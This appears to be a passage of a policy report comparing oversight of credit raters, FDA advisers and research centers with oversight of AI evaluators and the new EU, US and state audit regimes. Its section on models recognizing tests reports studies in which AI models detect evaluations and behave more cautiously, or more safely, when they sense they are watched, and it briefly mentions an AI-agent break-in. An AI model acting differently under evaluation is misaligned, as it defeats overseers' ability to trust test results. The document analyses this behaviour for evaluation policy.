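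Choosing better experts did not help much in American insurance regulation, because the regulators made the standard so lenient. After the crisis, the state regulators who supervise insurers stopped using ratings to set capital for mortgage securities and hired the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock to estimate the losses instead. The economists Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found that the new estimates were sound, but that the regulators had turned them into much lower capital requirements. By 2012 insurers had to hold about $4 billion against these securities, when the old system would have required about $19 billion.

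For most other bonds, the states still translate ratings directly into capital requirements, including private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. Insurers held fewer than 3,000 privately rated securities in 2019 and more than 8,000 in 2023. Much of this growth reflects the boom in private lending, but insurers also have an obvious incentive to look for a lenient agency, and outsiders cannot check the ratings because they never see them. The state regulators' own analysts have often judged such securities to be riskier than the private ratings implied.

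In November 2025, UBS chairman Colm Kelleher warned that insurers' use of small agencies to get favorable ratings was becoming a danger to the financial system. Since January 2026, the state regulators' analysts have been able to challenge a rating that looks at least three steps too generous and, after hearing from the insurer, replace it when setting capital requirements.

### The European panel's alerts

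AI evaluators' findings had no legal effect in Britain or the United States in 2023, so companies had little to gain by corrupting an evaluator. The EU has since given a group of outside experts a formal role in enforcement.

The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel on June 1, 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. It can also send one if it thinks a model meets the EU AI Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which depend mainly on how capable the model is. A simple majority must approve the alert, which must give facts and reasons.

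An alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as one with systemic risk, which requires the developer to assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

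One advantage the panel has over an FDA committee is that it can raise a subject officials have not asked about. The FDA committee that reviewed aducanumab, for example, never got to vote on accelerated approval. European experts who thought regulators had overlooked a danger could put it on record and give the Commission grounds to investigate. But the Commission still decides what to do next, and the panel can't demand a company's documents directly. A third of its members can support a request for them, but the AI Office may refuse it.

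The Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its full powers began in August 2026 (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, 2025), but it did not appoint the panel until ten months of that year had passed.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its requests. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million. An expert's warning can now lead to a fine of that size, which was impossible anywhere in 2023.

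### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review of new models but gave the reviewers' findings no legal effect. A developer can ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using the classified cyberattack tests that the order also established. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory license.

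The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if 30 days is too short. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited people briefed on the detailed framework as saying that it covers only closed models and does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

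The government's view has carried more weight than the word "voluntary" suggests. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions that led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and Sam Altman said the government had asked for this. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

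Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that these steps amount to a license in all but name. The center regularly criticizes the administration, but his argument is plausible because OpenAI, though legally free to refuse, had just seen what happened to a competitor. The comparison goes a little too far, because a license applicant normally knows what it has to prove and can appeal a refusal, whereas a developer in OpenAI's position had neither protection.

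The government's request carried force because the government had power over exports and was willing to use it, not because of the new review. The reviewers are mostly government officials, and outside evaluators have no guaranteed part in the process. The accord that companies signed with the White House in September promises independent audits. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, so a bad audit would not by itself stop a release.

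### Does more force bring more capture?

Credit ratings offer the clearest support for the claim that giving an expert's opinion legal force creates pressure for favorable opinions. The rules made a good rating valuable even when it was wrong, and the DBRS case shows that legal recognition alone changed companies' borrowing costs. Issuers then had a new reason to want more generous ratings from DBRS, though the case does not show that DBRS gave them.

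The FDA's experience suggests that keeping an expert's opinion advisory may only shift company pressure to the agency's staff. Biogen's 115 recorded contacts were with FDA staff, who would make the decision, and the advisers still voted against the drug. A company with limited time will concentrate on whoever makes the final decision. Advisers with no formal power may therefore be easier to keep independent, but their independence is of little use if the agency ignores them.

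Politicians can also have more reason to control an expert body whose opinions have practical consequences. Most private health insurers in the United States must cover the vaccines that a federal advisory committee recommends, once the government's disease control agency adopts the recommendation. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members and chose replacements. He said this was necessary to restore public trust and cited conflicts of interest. There would have been less reason to replace a committee with no influence over coverage, though this was not a case of capture by industry.

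There is still very little evidence for AI. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the American framework before officials finished it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy helps large companies that have seen the rules. This looks like the kind of influence Stigler described, but a voluntary program is hard to design without asking the companies that are supposed to join it. Excluding open models also spares some of the large developers' competitors from the review.

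Legal force can make an expert harder to mislead. Since August 2026, a developer that gives the AI Office false or incomplete information has risked a fine, whereas a company that misled the British Taskforce in 2023 risked mainly embarrassment. If evaluators' opinions affected releases but evaluators had no power to obtain the facts, companies would have a strong motive to hide problems and an easy way to do it.

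In Europe, a developer worried about its model would gain most if the panel issued no alert. It would only need to create enough doubt among the experts to prevent a majority for an alert, even if it couldn't persuade them that the model was safe. The AI Office could still investigate on its own, but outsiders might never learn that the panel had considered an alert. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing a short record of proposed alerts that failed, with the vote and the main reasons but without confidential details.

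## Who oversees the outside expert

A government that relies on outside experts needs a way to find out when one is doing the job badly and a way to respond. In the older models, responses range from a dismissal letter to a billion-dollar lawsuit. Overseers have been reluctant to use the strongest penalties on experts they could not easily replace.

### The five-year review of a research center

An agency must review each federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) at least every five years, before it renews the agreement. It must consider whether it still needs the center, whether another organization could do the work, and whether the center has been efficient, objective and independent. The head of the agency makes the final decision. The agreement must also include a plan for closing the center in an orderly way.

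These reviews had a poor reputation at first. A Senate subcommittee investigated the centers in 1992 and titled its report *Inadequate Federal Oversight of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. In 2008 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Defense Department's reviews had become fairly detailed. To review Lincoln Laboratory, the department had convened an outside panel that included former senior officers and the former president of another research center. Such people can recognize good research, but they come from the same small professional community as the center they are judging. GAO also thought two other departments' rules on center employees' personal conflicts of interest were too vague.

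Agencies rarely close a center. The number of FFRDCs fell from a peak of 74 in 1969 to about 40 by the mid-1990s and has stayed near that level since. A few centers may have closed and others opened while the total held steady, but an agency that has spent decades sending its hardest problems to one center would find it difficult to start again with another.

Punishing the organization that runs the center is easier. In February 2014 a drum of nuclear waste from Los Alamos National Laboratory burst in an underground repository because workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The Energy Department cut the operating company's fee for that year by about 90% and later declined to extend its contract. A new operator took over in 2018, but the laboratory kept most of its staff. Such penalties matter to the operator but do less to fix a problem in the staff's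 shared outlook.

### Dismissing an advisory committee

Advisory committees are much easier to get rid of. An agency can let a committee's two-year charter lapse unless a law requires the committee to exist. The official who appoints the members can also usually dismiss them at any time without showing that they did anything wrong.

The power to dismiss advisers is useful against one who has become too close to a company, but an official can use it just as easily against one whose conclusions are unwelcome. Health Secretary Kennedy cited conflicts of interest when he dismissed the whole vaccine advisory committee in June 2025. A study published that August by Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that the share of the committee's members with a reported conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The screening rules had apparently worked quite well, but they did not protect the members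 because Kennedy did not need to show that any of them had broken a rule.

In December 2025 the replacements voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine, and to leave the decision to parents and doctors when the mother had tested negative for the virus.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments and the new committee's votes. He found that Kennedy had probably violated FACA's requirement that a committee be fairly balanced, and that fewer than half the members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The ruling was preliminary, and the government said it would appeal.

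Congress wrote the balance requirement partly to stop private interests from dominating committees, but it also restrained a cabinet secretary. It limited only his choice of new members, and the 17 people he had dismissed did not get their seats back. Advisers cannot count on the same result in another court, since some judges have held that "fairly balanced" is too vague for them to enforce.

Officials of both parties have used the power to dismiss advisers. In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency, dismissed more than 40 members of two scientific committees, many of whom the previous administration had appointed. He said he was restoring the committees' integrity and invited the members to reapply. Congress could give advisers fixed terms and allow dismissal only for a stated cause. This would make mass dismissals harder, but it would also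 slow the removal of an adviser who really was serving the industry.

### How the SEC came to supervise rating agencies

For three decades, the SEC officially recognized rating agencies but largely did not supervise them. Its staff granted the status by letter, without published criteria, and did not inspect the agencies regularly. The three largest agencies still rated the energy company Enron a safe investment four days before it went bankrupt in December 2001.

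The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the letters with formal registration. A registered agency had to disclose its methods and past performance and manage its conflicts of interest. The SEC could inspect its records, censure it, suspend it or cancel its registration. Congress also barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The ban protected agencies that might downgrade the government's own debt. It also meant that the SEC could punish an agency for ignoring its own procedures but not for following bad ones.

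The new rules took effect in June 2007, after the agencies had already graded most of the mortgage securities that were about to fail. In 2010 Congress required the SEC to inspect every registered agency each year and publish a summary of what it found. The SEC has since imposed some substantial penalties. In 2013 it barred Egan-Jones, the investor-paid agency, from issuing officially recognized ratings of governments and asset-backed securities for 18 months, because the firm had overstated its experience when it applied. In 2015 S&P accepted a one-year ban on rating a common type of commercial mortgage security, after the SEC found that the firm had used a looser method than the one it described to investors.

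The SEC has never canceled the registration of Moody's, S&P or Fitch. Investors, issuers and fund managers depend on these three for most of their ratings, so removing one would disrupt the bond market and leave the other two with even less competition.

### Why it was hard to sue a rating agency

An investor who lost money on a badly graded bond could in principle sue the rating agency. The agencies' main defense was that the First Amendment protects a rating as an opinion on a matter of public interest, like a newspaper editorial. Under that standard, the investor had to show that the agency knew its statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth, not just that it had been careless. Orange County, California, which went bankrupt in 1994, sued S&P for about $2 billion over its ratings and settled for $140,000.

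After the financial crisis, some judges rejected this defense for ratings that an agency had given only to a select group of investors. In 2010 Congress tried to increase the agencies' liability, first by removing a rule that had protected them from being sued as experts when a bond's official sales documents included their ratings. The agencies avoided the new liability by refusing to let issuers include the ratings. Another rule required ratings in the documents for many asset-backed securities, so companies could not sell new ones. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce that requirement.

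The Justice Department had more success with a fraud law from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. It sued S&P in 2013, arguing that the company had promised investors objective ratings while letting business concerns influence them. S&P replied that its claims of independence were "puffery", too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The judge rejected that argument.

S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, divided between the federal government and a group of states. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for about $864 million. Both acknowledged facts about their conduct without admitting that they had broken the law. The sums were large enough to make future managers more careful, but the S&P settlement came about eight years after the worst ratings and the Moody's settlement about ten. By then many of the people who had approved the ratings had probably left,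 and shareholders bore most of the penalty.

### What happened to a careless AI evaluator in 2023

In 2023 neither Britain nor the United States had comparable oversight of AI evaluators. Nobody needed a license to test a frontier model. No official inspected evaluators' work, no law defined what they owed to people who relied on it, and no public body could bar an incompetent evaluator from practicing.

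Ordinary contracts gave clients some control over outside experts. The British government could stop working with a Taskforce partner, and an AI company could choose not to rehire its testers. But a company has little reason to drop a tester for being too lenient. If an evaluator had missed a dangerous ability in a model, the developer might have been the only one able to notice, and it would have had no duty to tell anyone.

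The evaluators' own AEF-1 standard, which came two years later, sets conditions for independence but creates no outside body that can punish a member for breaking them. The first American laws to give a government that power over AI auditors came in 2026.

### Why California started with the auditors

California's legislators had tried several times to require audits of AI companies. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required yearly independent audits of the largest developers, but the final law did not. *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several other bills that failed or lost their audit requirements. It also quotes industry groups' objection that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without settled procedures or any framework for disciplining auditors.

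On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that partly answer that objection. SB 813 lets the state recognize especially capable auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register that ordinary auditors have to join. The Government Operations Agency, part of the governor's administration, will run both.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The following day Newsom signed SB 1119, a separate law that requires companies that run companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two auditing laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

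### SB 813 and recognized verifiers

By January 1, 2028, the agency must decide how auditors can apply to become an "independent verification organization", or IVO. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and in choosing the measurements for that assessment. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the tests and methods it proposes to use.

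To judge independence, the agency must consider whether the organization manages its conflicts of interest and whether the company it assesses controls it. The company may still choose the organization and pay it at "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. This stops the company from paying more for a favorable result, but it could still reward a lenient organization by hiring it again, as issuers could with rating agencies.

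The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts that impair independence, poor records, security lapses, failure to follow proper standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the organization's integrity or competence. Each organization must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and relevant changes in its funding. The organization may remove trade secrets and security details from the report, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

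Companies will help write the standards. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Engineers from rival firms may well expose each other's self-serving proposals, but they also share an interest in standards that all their employers can meet cheaply.

A good audit gives a developer limited legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognized standard is relevant but does not settle the case. Earlier versions of the bill would have given certified developers a legal presumption in their favor. That would have made certification much more valuable to them and, as with credit ratings, valuable even when the certifier was wrong. Without that presumption, the final bill was easier to support, and the state Senate approved it 37 to 0.

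### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

AB 1405 applies to more auditors and has stricter rules. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows the safety plan that SB 53 requires it to publish would probably count. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon might not, unless it was part of such an audit. Some of the most important evaluations could therefore fall outside the law.

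The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes these rules on independence:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- An auditor may not review a system or process that it helped to design or run.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek, discuss or accept a job with the company during it.
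- A firm may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The ban on job talks addresses one of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. But an auditor could finish an audit on Friday and start negotiating with the company on Monday. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* shows the committee tightening the rules on such moves in 2025, but the legislature later dropped the waiting period. A long wait would have discouraged some good people from becoming auditors, since the companies they audit are also the main employers in their field.

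Suppose that in 2029 a registered firm approves a developer's safety procedures without noticing that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. One of the firm's employees notices and reports it through the agency's website. The firm is not allowed to punish the employee. The agency can investigate and ask for information, and the firm must keep the documents behind its findings for ten years. If the agency finds a violation, it must give the firm written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the finding. It can then remove the firm from the register, which would bar it from selling covered audits in California, and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

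If the employee keeps quiet, the agency may never find out. The law does not provide for routine inspections, and the audit report goes to the company that paid for it, with no general duty to publish it or send it to the state. An honest report has to describe any material gaps in the evidence the auditor saw, but this will help the developer's managers more than the public. The SEC, by contrast, inspects rating agencies every year whether or not anyone has complained.

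Unlike other outside experts, licensed accountants count as meeting the law's independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the agency must refer violations to the state's accountancy board instead of handling them itself. This avoids duplicating a system that can already revoke an accountant's license. The board knows financial audits well, but it may struggle to tell whether an accounting firm used a sensible test for an AI system.

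### Connecticut, Illinois and Virginia

WilmerHale counts California as the third state to enact an independent verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia, although Virginia has only ordered a study. Illinois took nearly the opposite approach to California. It requires audits but relies on general auditing standards instead of a state register of auditors.

| State | Must developers be audited? | How the state oversees auditors |
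|---|---|---|
| California | Not under SB 813 or AB 1405 | Register, optional designation, removal after notice |
| Connecticut | No | Approval of up to five organizations, which the state can revoke |
| Illinois | Yes, every year for the largest frontier developers | General auditing standards and access to audit reports |
| Virginia | No | Study only |

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) takes effect in October 2027 and sets up a pilot program that runs until March 2031. Under the act, an organization that wants to verify AI models must propose its own definition of acceptable risk and the measurements it will use to decide whether a model meets it. The state's Department of Consumer Protection then decides whether to approve the organization. This lets the state use expertise it doesn't have, but officials must judge a definition of acceptable risk that they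 could not have written.

Connecticut's grounds for revocation go further than California's. The consumer protection commissioner can revoke approval if a verified model causes a kind of harm the program was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. Few overseers of outside experts can respond so directly when an expert is wrong, and the SEC cannot do so with credit ratings. This power should work reasonably well for common harms, but for a catastrophe that might happen once or never, the verifier's record would look perfect until the failure.

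The commissioner can also revoke a verifier's approval after deciding that its participation "would not be in the public interest". This power would help with unforeseen misconduct, but a commissioner could also use it against a verifier that had embarrassed the governor or an important local employer. California gives registered auditors more protection by requiring notice and a chance to respond. SB 813 leaves the equivalent procedure for designated verifiers to the agency.

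In Connecticut, a developer may use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for the risks that the verifier checked. The developer cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make corrections the verifier required. These limits are sensible, because a company could otherwise pay for a certificate and then show it to the officials investigating the company.

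The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, covers developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California committee's analysis, written before he signed it, auditors must have access to all the material they reasonably need. Their reports must describe any serious departures from the law and any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the reports, and the developer must publish a summary. Illinois officials can therefore read the audits of the largest developers, which California's agency will not routinely do. But Illinois has no register of auditors, so it cannot remove an auditor from one for careless work.

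Virginia's legislators considered a licensing system but instead asked a state commission whether one would be feasible. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gave the commission until November 1, 2026, to report. The commission also had to assess whether measurable indicators of AI risk were available. It makes sense to ask this before licensing experts, who would need such indicators to measure risk.

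### Supporters and critics of the new laws

Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, argues that governments should set the safety goals and let competing expert organizations decide how to test for them, because legislators cannot keep up with the technology. Companies would join voluntarily to gain a trusted seal and evidence they could use in lawsuits. Fathom says it takes no corporate money, so it lacks the obvious financial motive for creating a market in audits. The Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter, told the committee that no reliable standards existed for who was qualified to test advanced AI.

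OpenAI supported both California laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A large developer may sincerely want competent auditors, but it also gets a say in their standards, keeps the right to choose among them, and can afford them more easily than a smaller rival.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because it thought California would create its own auditing rules while national and international rules were still developing. TechNet, another industry group, warned that companies could face incompatible requirements in different states. This is a fair concern for a firm that has to explain the same model to several sets of auditors. SB 813 reduces the problem by directing the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept audits a company has already had done for a similar purpose.

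The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier plan for a seven-member standards commission, arguing that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Encode, an advocacy group that wanted changes to the bill, thought the governor would appoint too many of the commission's members, and the bill's author agreed to give legislative leaders two of the appointments. The final law dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency and its working groups. That may bring in more expertise, but it leaves the power to designate and remove verifiers with an agency that answers to the governor, which Encode had wanted to avoid.

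Some supporters point to financial auditing as a model. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that a single fraud can destroy an audit firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts. But that risk did not stop Andersen from approving them. In 2002, Congress concluded that reputation was not enough and created a board that regularly inspects the firms that audit public companies, reviews some of their audits and can bar them from the work.

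In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal proposal called the Great American AI Act. According to the committee's analysis, the largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records. A federal center would license the verifiers, receive their audit results, and suspend or expel verifiers that broke the rules. Because the center would see every audit, it could compare verifiers and look more closely at one that never found a problem.

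## How AI differs in measurement, speed and supply of experts

A regulator can remove a careless verifier from a register only if someone can tell that the verifier was careless. Credit ratings can be checked, though it takes years, because borrowers either repay or default. AI evaluators have much less to compare their judgments with. They also get less time than drug reviewers, and they come from a small pool of people, many of whom have worked for the developers or could soon do so. Copying every safeguard from the older models would not solve these problems.

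### Checking a rating against defaults

S&P publishes the share of companies at each grade that later defaulted. Its long-run averages, for companies it has rated around the world since 1981, are roughly these:

| Grade | Defaulted within one year | Defaulted within five years |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0% | 0.3% |
| AA | Under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| A | Under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| BBB | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| BB | 0.6% | 6% |
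| B | 3% | 16% |
| CCC or lower | 27% | 45% |

Of 1,000 companies that S&P grades BBB, about 15 should default within five years. If 60 do, S&P probably gave BBB to companies that deserved BB. A recession could explain some of the extra defaults, but then other agencies' BBB companies should have defaulted more often too.

Mortgage securities did badly on this kind of check. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. Moody's cut 73% of them to junk, meaning below investment grade.

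Defenders of the agencies reply, as Mandel argued, that the grades still ranked the securities in the right order. A downgrade is also only a revised opinion from an agency whose first rating was wrong, and many downgraded securities later paid most of what they owed. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in 2018 that AAA mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. That is far less than the downgrades suggest, but several times the normal loss on AAA company bonds.

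People still disagree about how badly the agencies failed, but they can settle much of the argument by counting missed payments. Although the count came too late to prevent the crisis, it gave Congress, the courts and economists evidence to use afterward.

Drug reviewers also learn eventually whether their judgments were right. Before a large trial starts, the company and the FDA normally agree on its endpoint, the result that will count as success, such as fewer heart attacks over three years. After approval, doctors and companies report side effects. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2017 that 71 of the 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed a safety withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety alert. For half of those 71 drugs, the first such action came more than four years after approval. The record therefore builds slowly, but it will eventually reveal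 a panel that keeps missing the same kind of danger.

### What an AI evaluator has to go on

In 2023 AI evaluators had no agreed test and hardly any record of outcomes. Suppose one evaluator tested a model leniently because it wanted to be hired again, and another worked honestly but missed the same danger. Both would report finding nothing serious. Both would look right if nothing went wrong in the next year. If something did go wrong, both could say that nobody knew how to test for it.

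A model can pass a good test without a single failure and still fail many times in use. If it behaves safely in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handled 10 million similar requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is often the hardest thing to establish.

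Researchers have made progress on measurement since then, but the basic tools are still crude. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and found that only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a difference between two models' scores is real or due to chance.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out to address the unclear real-world meaning of benchmark scores. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and worked out the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" is much easier to interpret than a benchmark score, and it has become a common way to track AI progress.

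However, it was not designed as a safety limit. An attacker who can try again doesn't need a model that succeeds half the time. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, 22 independent attempts have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success. An evaluator therefore needs to know what a model can do at its best, which is hard to establish from its failures. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it found no more ability than in the best public models, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. Another team with better tools might have found more ability.

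Measurement works best where a result is easy to check. Evaluators can compare models' hacking abilities with some confidence because they can see whether a piece of attack code breaks into a test computer. It is much harder to measure whether a model gives useful help to someone planning a biological weapon, because nobody would let a test volunteer build one.

### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had models classify 1,000 transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

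A model's ability to recognize a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic examined this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, by suppressing the internal activity that seemed to represent the model's awareness of being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more often, so some of its good behavior in ordinary tests may have depended on recognizing them.

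The tester's identity can matter too. In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment that kept the task the same but changed who the model thought was asking. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies, and reasoned at greater length and more critically. The effects were small on average, so they don't invalidate every published evaluation. But newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they recognize the person, as older ones sometimes did, which makes the problem harder to notice.

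Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a good precedent. The company programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests, and American researchers found the first signs of the fraud by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real use cannot reveal a problem before it happens. Both are right, and an evaluator probably needs tests to look for dangers that have not yet appeared and samples of real use to judge how far to trust the tests.

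Real failures are also starting to give evaluators a record to compare with their predictions. One example is the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026. But there have been only a handful of these incidents, whereas S&P has records of thousands of defaults. Developers also change their models and safeguards after each incident, so the next model may not fail in the same way.

### Months for a drug, days for a model

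The FDA aims to finish an ordinary review of a new kind of drug about a year after the company applies. AI evaluators rarely get anything close to that:

| Review | Time available |
|---|---|
| FDA, ordinary review of a new kind of drug | About 12 months |
| FDA, priority review | About 8 months |
| GPT-4, before its release in 2023 | 6 months |
| OpenAI's o3, before its release in 2025 | Days |
| US government, voluntary review under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days |

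The figures for the two OpenAI models come from a Financial Times investigation in April 2025. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the newspaper's finding that testers had become less thorough and had too few resources as the company tried to keep up with its competitors. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, so testers given a week would have missed them.

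According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's*, METR, one of the outside groups that tested o3, said that it had worked "in a relatively short time" and had given the model only simple software for using tools and working through a task. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. This warning is useful to readers, but the published result was still probably too low, by an unknown amount.

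The comparison with drugs exaggerates the gap in one respect, because more computers can speed up AI testing but not a three-year drug trial. The FDA spends its year reviewing the results of trials that took much longer, whereas an AI evaluator can run thousands of tests at once. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and there is no reason to doubt that some tests that took weeks in 2023 took hours in 2025.

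Work that needs people is harder to speed up. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) roughly estimated what a thorough audit of one model would need if the risks were high. One to three people could run the standard automated benchmarks in a week. Having weapons specialists probe the model for dangerous knowledge would take ten to 100 people working for a month. Other teams would need about as long to study how people use the model and how it might affect society. By these estimates, a 30-day review is just about long enough if a large team is ready on the first day.

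Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness, and that the final order cut the review from a proposed 90 days to 30. Under the order, however, the 30 days start before developers give a model to other trusted partners, so the public may not get it until some time after the review period ends.

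Experts in older regulatory systems have also done worse work when rushed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that in 2006 Moody's gave its AAA grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed an early version of that finding, but both sides could use the drugs' later safety records as evidence. An AI evaluator who suspects that a deadline spoiled an assessment would have no comparable records to check.

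If a government held back a closed model for a year so that evaluators could test it, anyone might be able to download something similar before the review ended. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A review of a month or two is easier to defend because it could give software companies time to fix the flaws the model can find, and few competitors would catch up in the meantime.

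### Testing before the last minute

Evaluators could also start earlier. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public does, and the danger can depend as much on how well the company monitors its systems as on the model itself. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, as METR has begun to do at Anthropic.

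This would relieve the time pressure, because an evaluator who had followed a model for months would not have to learn everything about it in the last week. But it could make capture more likely. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticize people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

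Banks have had examiners on their premises for decades, so regulators know how to reduce the risk. They can move examiners to a different company every few years and have someone off-site review their work. Both remedies take a lot of staff, and an organization with six suitable people cannot easily rotate them among five developers.

### Where the experts come from

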